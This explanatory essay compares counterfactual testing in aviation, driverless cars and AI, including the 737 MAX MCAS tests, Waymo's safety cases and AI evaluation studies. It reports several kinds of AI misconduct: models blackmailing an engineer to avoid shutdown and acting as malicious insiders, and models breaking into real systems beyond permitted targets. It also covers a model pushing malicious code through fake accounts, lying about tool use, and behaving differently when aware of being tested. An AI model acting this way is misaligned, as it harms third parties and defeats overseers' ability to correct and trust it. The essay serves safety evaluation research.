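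Boeing used an engineering simulator to assess how pilots would cope if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. The test moved the tail as fast and for as long as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement.

| What the pilots experienced | Boeing's tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nose moves down, control column becomes heavier | Yes | Yes |
| Trim wheel turns by itself | Yes | Yes |
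| Control column shakes to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts that airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alerts that altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric trim and then trimming by hand. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft. On this basis it classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training were, so optimistic assumptions about pilots also reduced the protection available if they responded badly.

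The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They countered several nose-down movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The accident crew countered more than 20 movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. Later data suggest the switches were on again before MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, so even the flight that landed safely is evidence against the assumption.

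Boeing's scenario was at fault because it started with the movement of the tail instead of the failed sensor. The tail movement was a real part of the accidents, and the simulator may have reproduced its effect on the aircraft perfectly. The NTSB doesn't report any error in the simulator's physics. But Boeing in effect kept the rest of the cockpit normal, although the sensor failure would also have made the control column shake and the instruments conflict. A more accurate simulator running the same scenario would still have left out those effects.

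The assumptions about how pilots would respond were a separate weakness. Adding the missing alerts would have made the tests more realistic, but Boeing would still have needed to observe how a range of pilots behaved without telling them what was coming. The investigators of US Airways Flight 1549 had at least allowed 35 seconds for a crew to understand its emergency. In the NTSB's announcement, chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to approve the aircraft and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once.

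The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

### What carries over to AI systems

Collision avoidance has an unusually simple baseline, because when engineers remove TCAS from a simulated encounter, both aircraft continue on their planned paths for about a minute. Removing an automated driving system from a car, however, requires them to choose a replacement driver. An AI model that writes software or gives medical advice poses the same difficulty, because without it people would do the work another way. The distinction between unresolved and induced harm still applies to such a model, but its makers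 would have to justify the baseline before calculating a ratio.

Aircraft encounters are also easier to simulate. A short list of numbers describes two converging aircraft, and the laws of flight stay the same when a manufacturer updates its software. Nobody has a comparable list for the situations that a general-purpose AI model may encounter. An AI developer can draw millions of test cases from a statistical model of past use, but has less reason than aviation researchers to expect those cases to cover the dangerous situations.

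Governments could more easily copy aviation's arrangements for data and ownership. Lincoln Laboratory developed most of the encounter models described in the public guide *em overview*, so developers and critics can test a system on the same encounters. The FAA led the development of ACAS Xa, while SESAR tested successive versions for Europe in 17 fast simulations and one in real time. The separation between development and testing was incomplete, since EUROCONTROL adapted its encounter model from Lincoln Laboratory's and could have inherited a structural flaw. But there was much more separation than in the 737 MAX assessment, where the manufacturer chose the scenario, ran the simulator and rated the hazard, and the FAA reviewed the result. A regulator could require AI developers to supply records of real use to an outside body like Lincoln Laboratory, with protection for users' privacy.

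The lesson of the 737 MAX also applies to developers who rely on a human supervisor to catch an AI system's mistakes. A test that shows the supervisor a clearly flagged mistake on an otherwise normal screen repeats Boeing's omission. The test should include any false readings and competing alarms that the underlying fault would produce.

Aviation's slow pace may be the hardest thing for AI developers to copy. EUROCONTROL's safety simulations took about three months of computing, and nearly all the radar data behind its 2022 results dated from 2015 and 2016. That was tolerable because collision avoidance systems change only about once every ten years. EUROCONTROL still wanted continued monitoring, because engineers had recently needed more than a year to find and correct two faults in approved TCAS equipment. A developer that replaces its AI model every few months would have to repeat much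 of the testing each time, or show that the earlier results still apply to the new version.

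## Testing AI models in simulated situations

AI developers have no equivalent of aviation's encounter models, but they can restart the actual software from a recorded point as many times as they like, which crash investigators can't do with a human driver. Tests of AI models differ in how much they use such restarts and in what they hold fixed.

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What it can show |
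|---|---|---|---|
| Invented situation | The model, or a detail of the story | A scenario that the testers wrote | Whether a model can behave in a certain way |
| Rerun of a recorded conversation or incident | The prompt, the model version or a safeguard | The record up to the chosen point | What another model or an extra warning would probably have changed |
| Comparison with people who lack the model | Whether people can use the model | The task, the time allowed and people's other tools | How much the model adds to what people can do |

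### Invented situations

In a 2025 experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer acted as malicious insiders in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goal.

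In the best-known scenario, from an earlier test of Claude Opus 4, the model learns from emails that it will soon be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The model often threatens to expose the affair. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of the scenario in *Agentic Misalignment*.

Critics called such scenarios contrived, and they were partly right. The testers closed off the harmless options and put the compromising email where the model would find it. A model trained on a lot of fiction may also recognize how such a story is supposed to go.

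The usual reply is that the experiment tests whether a behaviour can occur, not how often it does. One clear case is enough to refute a claim that safety training has eliminated blackmail. Frequency in real use depends partly on how often the situation arises, which the experiment doesn't measure. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 80% of runs of a scenario that arises once in 10 million conversations. Suppose also that users ask for a source in 1% of conversations, and that the model invents one in 0.1% of those. Invented sources would then be 125 times as common as blackmail.

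This reply is sound as long as nobody quotes the 80% figure as a risk to ordinary users. But it also depends on the assumption that the model would act the same way in a real situation.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It is an unusual fidelity failure because the model can detect the flaw in the simulation and change its behaviour in response, whereas a tyre on a simulated road cannot.

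*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) measured the problem in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by comparing real ChatGPT conversations with replays of real conversations and with conventional tests. The last column of the table covers tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions.

| | Real use | Replayed use | Scheming tests |
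|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the exchange as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning text shows awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The reasoning text discusses oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% |

An alignment test checks whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Even a mathematics exam scored 99.9% on the measure in the top row, because its format showed that it was a test. Recognition matters less there, since it doesn't make the problems easier.

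Newer models very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. To find out whether the model also acted on such thoughts, Anthropic examined its internal activity during the company's own audits. It found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The blogger cheema gives these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

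That objection is a good one, because a model that thinks a situation is fake may behave better or worse than it would in a real one. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less often when it stated that it was in a test. But in Anthropic's later simulations of hacking exercises, models did serious harm only in runs where they described something in the situation as fake. A model may hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but attack if it believes it is playing a game. A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. It has to run the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs of a test, and report both results.

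Reading the model's reasoning text won't always reveal that it is aware of being tested. The Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests of an earlier model, describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) also finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening.

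More realistic tests are possible, at least for some tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated coding sessions inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. The models did little better than chance at telling these sessions from real use. Williams and colleagues simulated OpenAI's internal coding work, using a second model to imitate the responses of files and online services. When the second model had the original session, a copy of the code and other records, a judge trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

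### Real systems mistaken for a test

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the opposite mistake. In four hacking exercises, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. Instead, they broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

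Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into unrelated systems after losing contact with the practice target. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no intended solution inside the permitted area. Such a test might well have seemed contrived in 2025.

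Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. That explanation implies the counterfactual that the models would have stopped if they had known the systems were real. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

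In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers had tested the counterfactual for three of the incidents. They cut the record at a chosen point, edited the model's most recent input, and let the model continue. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' replies. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system is real | Says it may be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%; still acts outside the exercise in about 45% |
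| Mythos 5 | Unambiguous statement that the system is on the public internet | Never uploads the package by the original route; looks for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before the action | Stops in 90%, compared with none without the reminder |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stops in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company has existed for years | Engages with the company's system in 67%, compared with 69% unedited |
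| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system forbidding access | Engages in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Explicit prohibition from the operator | Never engages |

Mythos 5 changed its behavior when told outright that the system was real, but not in response to evidence strong enough to change what it wrote. Whether it would have stopped had it known therefore depends on what counts as knowing. Belief that it was in a simulation does not explain what Opus 4.7 did, because its reasoning had already described the target as a real company. It stopped only when something made clear that it lacked permission.

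Another comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 read the evidence in a biased way. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions during the incident. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and the original model had to raise the question itself. Even so, the gap is too wide to be explained by a lack of clues.

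These reruns share a weakness with Waymo's comparison driver, which took over a car already travelling at the speed the software had chosen. A rerun that starts at the 67th action keeps the 66 before it, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour may simply continue what was already under way. The reminder results suggest that this tendency to continue is strong. They are better evidence of how to interrupt such an episode than of how often one would begin.

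Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

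### Trying newer models in the same situation

Anthropic also had newer models continue the old records. In reruns starting just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the malicious package, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Claude Opus 5 every time. In reruns of the research model's record, however, Opus 5 almost never declined. Each rerun covered a single turn, and the newer models were continuing actions that a different model had chosen.

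To avoid that problem, Anthropic built simulated versions of the hacking exercise and ran the models from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The difference between the two newer models could easily be due to chance. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

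The gap between the older and newer models is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking depends on the scenario. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the simulations, although its chart puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70% and Mythos 5 at 59% in the simulation that tested attempts to escape a closed environment. The pre-release tests also missed an important weakness. The earlier system card had rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, but in the simulated hacking exercise, Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions in 39% of runs, less than half the rate of Mythos 5.

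The simulations can't fully reproduce the original mistake either. Models in the incidents wrongly called their surroundings simulated, but the same claim is true in a replica. A separate incident at AISI raises the same difficulty. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in a hacking exercise, and models acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

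Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's exercise in simulated replicas. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This seems right for models that will work unsupervised, since a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are simulated will attack real ones when it is mistaken.

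Newer models also behaved better in reruns of this incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training improved the models or the models noticed they were being evaluated. To settle this, testers would have to vary how much the replica looks like a test and check whether the improvement persists, because more runs of the same replica would not distinguish the two explanations.

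### What no recurrence in 50 runs means

After an incident, a developer may fix something, rerun the situation 50 times and report that the behaviour never came back. If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5.8% chance of failing in each run, it has about a 5% chance of completing 50 independent runs without a failure. A true failure rate of nearly 6% is therefore compatible with 50 clean runs at 95% confidence. If people ran the system 10,000 times a day in such situations, that rate would mean about 580 failures a day. After n clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

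Small tests can miss even common problems. Mythos 5 acted without permission in 9 of 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. At that rate, a test of five runs would have a 31% chance of missing the problem.

Testing the fix also requires a comparison with the unchanged system. If the behaviour occurred in only 5.5% of runs before the change, there would be about a 6% chance of not seeing it in fifty runs of the old version. Its absence from fifty runs of the new version is therefore only modest evidence that the fix had any effect. The developer should rerun the old version under the same conditions and report both counts.

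Runs that share a scenario are often not independent. If 50 runs consist of five repeats in each of ten scenarios, and all the repeats of a scenario come out the same way, the test contains only ten independent observations, and the limit rises from 5.8% to 26%. Most real tests fall between this extreme and full independence. Fifty repeats of one incident may estimate the rate in that situation quite well, but they can't be used to estimate the rate in situations that differ from it.

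### Replaying real conversations

Replaying real conversations avoids the need to invent test situations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an older ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, cut each one after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted bad behaviour in these replies to forecast how often it would occur after release. Once the new model was released, the same graders counted bad behaviour in real conversations to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

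The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows four of them in cases per 100,000 replies, ordered from one of the most accurate forecasts to the least accurate.

| | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
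| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a decrease when the behaviour in fact became more common. But lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast correctly predicted a rise that anyone relying on the old model's record would have missed.

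Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. Of the 20 behaviours, 11 had rates that changed by at least half, and the forecasts were closer for 8 of those. That is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much.

The replays did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour. Across three releases, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the usual tests. Among the 13 larger changes, the replays were right in 12 cases and the usual tests in 7.

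To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. Both the model and its users were the right ones, so any remaining gap from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The main suspected cause was a difference between the software used for the replays and the software that served real users. OpenAI says it has since corrected this difference, but it won't be clear whether the correction worked until the next set of forecasts.

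The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They revised the forecasts afterwards but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected two errors they found after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made their method look worse. They report all of these changes and the results at each stage in the paper, which is a good reason to trust the account even though OpenAI was testing its own models.

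This kind of replay resembles log replay in driving because the user's earlier messages stay the same even if the new model would have led the conversation elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, so keeping the messages fixed may do little harm in ordinary chat. But it would be a poor way to look for failures like those in the hacking exercises, where each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. The main forecasts also left out business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files.

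Replays can also miss rare failures. The researchers registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. In a sample of 700,000, that rate would produce about 20 cases, and the researchers would very likely find at least ten of them in their audit. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear. OpenAI therefore recommends conventional tests for rare, severe risks and replays for the range of problems users are likely to meet.

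Outsiders can't normally obtain private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) set out to address this problem in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor could use such a forecast to spot a tenfold increase in some behaviour, but not to check a company's claim of a 20% improvement.

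### Comparing with people who lack the model

If a model might help someone do harm, the relevant counterfactual is what that person could have done without it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists biology and chemistry assistance among the areas AISI has tested. In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model on a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, but researchers still must decide what the group without the model may use.

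In an invented trial, 30% of beginners complete a difficult planning exercise with the help of a new model. The table compares them with three possible control groups.

| What the control group may use | Share who succeed | Apparent effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 15 times as many succeed |
| Internet search | 12% | 2.5 times as many |
| Internet search and last year's free model | 25% | 1.2 times as many |

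All three comparisons are accurate, and a company could choose any of them for its press release. Internet search is the natural comparison for measuring what AI adds in total, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to switch those off or count them as part of the control group's tools. Last year's model is the right comparison for measuring the effect of one more release. With 100 people in each group, however, the difference between 30% and 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so researchers could not tell a small effect from none.

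The result also depends on the participants' skill. If experts succeeded 85% of the time without the model and 88% with it, the exercise would be too easy to measure how much the model can help experts. Beginners who have never used an AI model may ask it poor questions, and an hour's training could change the result more than switching models would. Participants should therefore resemble the people the company is worried about.

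A study's time limit can create or hide an effect. If 30% of participants succeed within a day with the model and 12% without it, the model looks powerful, but if both groups reach 50% after a month, it mainly saved time. Saving time may still be important where speed is dangerous, as in a cyberattack on a flaw that engineers are about to fix, but it matters less if the attacker can wait. Measuring both groups at several points would show whether the model lets more people succeed eventually or mainly helps them succeed sooner.

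The choice of control group matters more as releases accumulate. If each new model raises the success rate by a fifth over the one before, every release can pass a comparison with its predecessor, yet after five releases about two and a half times as many people succeed. Limiting one control group in every trial to the same older tools would reveal the increase.

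## Placing a simulation in a safety case

Even a well-validated comparison with a human driver supports only a small part of the claim that a company's cars are safe. In a safety case, the company has to state which part. Aurora, describing its own framework, calls evidence without a claim "simply trivia". The company starts with a top claim, such as "this automated driving system is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Phoenix", and divides it into smaller claims, such as those about the sensors, the driving and the remote staff, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. At every step, the company argues that the smaller claims or the evidence are sufficient to support the claim above them.

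According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain one from the start of a system's development until they retire it. A simulation of last year's software may therefore not support this year's safety case.

### A worked fragment

Suppose a company claims that its driving system responds at least as well as a careful driver when a pedestrian suddenly enters the car's path. Its evidence is 2,000 simulated conflicts, in which the system hit 60 pedestrians and a reference driver model hit 90. This result supports the claim only if four other claims hold.

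| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the positions, speeds and sightlines are accurate enough | Sensor logs, checked against a survey of the road | Some pedestrians were visible earlier than the logs suggest |
| Comparison: the driver model behaves like a careful driver | Tests against attentive people in real near-crashes | The model takes over at a speed the system chose |
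| Scenarios: the conflicts represent those the cars will meet | A sampling rule fixed before the first run | No conflict involves a child crossing between queuing cars |
| Simulator: it predicts collisions and impact speeds closely enough | Track tests with dummies | All the tests took place on dry roads |

The argument is that if all four hold, the system's advantage in the simulation should carry over to real roads. A company that uses a model like NIEON, which gives the simulated driver the system's speed, should narrow its claim to "at least as well as an attentive driver who meets the pedestrian at the same speed". It then needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, about how the system approaches places where pedestrians might appear.

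### How likely is the whole argument to hold?

If each supporting claim is 90% likely to hold, and the four are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

So there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one claim fails, although each looked strong by itself. For a 90% chance that all of them hold, each claim would have to be about 97% likely.

The claims are probably not independent. For example, if the logs show pedestrians appearing later than they really did, the inputs are wrong, and so is any driver model fitted to those logs. When claims tend to fail together, the chance that all four hold is higher than the 66% for independent claims. If half of the doubt about each claim comes from a single shared cause, the chance is 77%. It could be as low as 60%, if no two claims ever fail at once, or as high as 90%, if they always fail together.

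None of these figures is the probability that the system is as good as a careful driver. If the scenarios are unrepresentative, the system may still be excellent, but the company has lost its evidence that it is.

The 90% is also hard to justify. Track tests can measure a simulator's braking error, but no experiment gives the probability that 2,000 conflicts are representative, so somebody has to judge it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create "an illusion of rigor". In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers considered scoring the evidence numerically but did not report point estimates, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They instead used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

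The argument for using numbers anyway is that words can hide how doubts accumulate. A reader who sees four "well supported" claims may assume that the conclusion is well supported too. Numbers also show where more work would help. If confidence in the scenario claim is only 60%, combined confidence falls to 44%, and no improvement to the other three claims can raise it above 60%. Rough figures are enough for this purpose, but a single precise figure for an entire safety case deserves much less trust.

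### Defeaters and counterexamples

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a stated reason why an argument might fail. The last column of the table lists four. A defeater can count against the claim itself, as when a careful driver stops in time and the system doesn't, or against the evidence, as when dry-road tests can't establish how a car stops in the rain. *Defeater Cards* proposes recording why someone raised each defeater, what they assumed, and how much it could weaken the argument. These records are most useful when a company dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check the reasons.

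Looking for defeaters can lead engineers to run different tests than they would to gather support. Suppose the system brakes late for people pushing bicycles, and one conflict in 5,000 involves such a person. A random sample of 2,000 conflicts has a 67% chance of containing none. An engineer who asks what might confuse the software could build that conflict deliberately. This failure would refute a claim that the system matches a careful driver in every conflict, but not a claim that it does so on average, so the company has to say which it means.

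### The confirmation-bias objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Because people asked to show that a system is safe will usually find reasons to think it is, she recommends trying to show that it is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. The Review concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

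This is strong evidence that a safety case can give false assurance, but weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because people with the same assumption might have done any other kind of analysis just as badly. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

Independent review is one remedy. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice when they examined a safety case from Google DeepMind. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. To avoid groupthink, they read the case separately before discussing it. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

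Reviews differ in what they examine. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme, reviewing its policies and interviewing staff, and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure and uses it. But Waymo doesn't report that the auditors reran any simulations or reached their own conclusion about whether the cars were safe.

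Another remedy is to write the doubts into the safety case as defeaters. This works only if somebody has to resolve them. DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own argument but, according to Barrett and colleagues, neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

Monitoring after release can reveal mistakes that everyone missed, but by then the public is exposed to them. A company can reduce that exposure by starting with few vehicles and adding more only if the results match its predictions.

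### How Waymo combines its evidence

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of Waymo's method, which combined closed-course tests, public-road driving and simulation, including reruns of events in which a safety driver took over. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company builds a safety case.

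The latest version appears to be the one that Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. A company post from 24 September 2026, by Waymo (2026), still refers readers to a paper for the acceptance criteria. The 2025 method has twelve criteria, and counterfactual simulation contributes most directly to two:

- Collision avoidance testing compares the system with a reference driver, such as NIEON, in conflicts that other road users start. Waymo grades the scenarios in groups, so the system can do worse than the reference driver in one conflict and still pass.
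- Predicted collision risk estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity, by combining real collisions with simulated ones, and compares the result with a human rate.

Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and problems that appear after release. The Santa Monica dispute over approach speed would fall mainly under traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues write that no single criterion is sufficient, so doing better than NIEON is only part of what Waymo needs to show.

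According to University of York guidance, some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, because simulation can show that a system copes with conditions engineers already know to be dangerous but is less suited to conditions nobody has thought of.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. A committee of senior staff weighs the twelve results and makes a recommendation, because Waymo considers it impossible at present to combine all the risks into one number. A safety board then decides whether to release the software, where, and for how many miles. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has sometimes blocked a release.

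The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. But they all work for Waymo, and the paper leaves out the numerical targets. Outsiders can therefore judge the method's design but not whether a particular release should have passed.

### What standards and laws require

UL 4600, whose principal author was Koopman, is a voluntary American standard for evaluating driverless vehicles. Its third edition appeared in 2023. Webb and colleagues explained when the standard was new that a company following it must state safety goals and argue from evidence that its system meets them, but can choose its own design process and safety methods. The company can therefore rely heavily on simulation if it can justify doing so.

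The UN rules adopted in June 2026 are more specific. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical requirements under two agreements, and that a UN official expects them to take effect in January 2027. Under the older agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted under the other agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that group decides whether to adopt the rules domestically, so the UN vote alone doesn't bind Waymo in America.

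R185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires the manufacturer to set metrics and targets for how well its scenarios cover the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case. A large mileage total alone would not be enough, but Foretellix, which sells software for demonstrating this coverage, goes too far in saying that miles driven are not evidence, since real-world testing is one of the three kinds of evidence that assessors consider.

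The simulator company rFpro writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the rules set no minimum fidelity but require manufacturers to explain any differences between simulated and real results. An amendment proposed shortly before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require them to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. In the worked fragment, the company would have to disclose that it had tested its simulator only on dry roads.

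Assessors can run their own checks, and a European Commission proposal allows these to be virtual, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Virtual checks that use the manufacturer's simulator will repeat any errors in it. The details may still change. Safety-case provisions are on the agenda of a UN working group that meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim is a counterfactual claim about a whole population. The Act leaves the details of testing to later rules and sets no standard for simulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

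In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object that virtual tests concentrate on avoiding collisions, while a careful and competent driver also anticipates hazards and doesn't park across two spaces. They also doubt that anyone can use national collision statistics to prove an overall benefit before release.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

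In 2024, several researchers proposed safety cases for advanced AI models. Clymer and colleagues distinguished arguments that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy, and that other trustworthy AI systems vouch for it. Geoffrey Irving described AISI's interest in safety cases that August, and Buhl and colleagues described how developers and governments might use them. None of these proposals included a completed case for a real model.

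In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It uses tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

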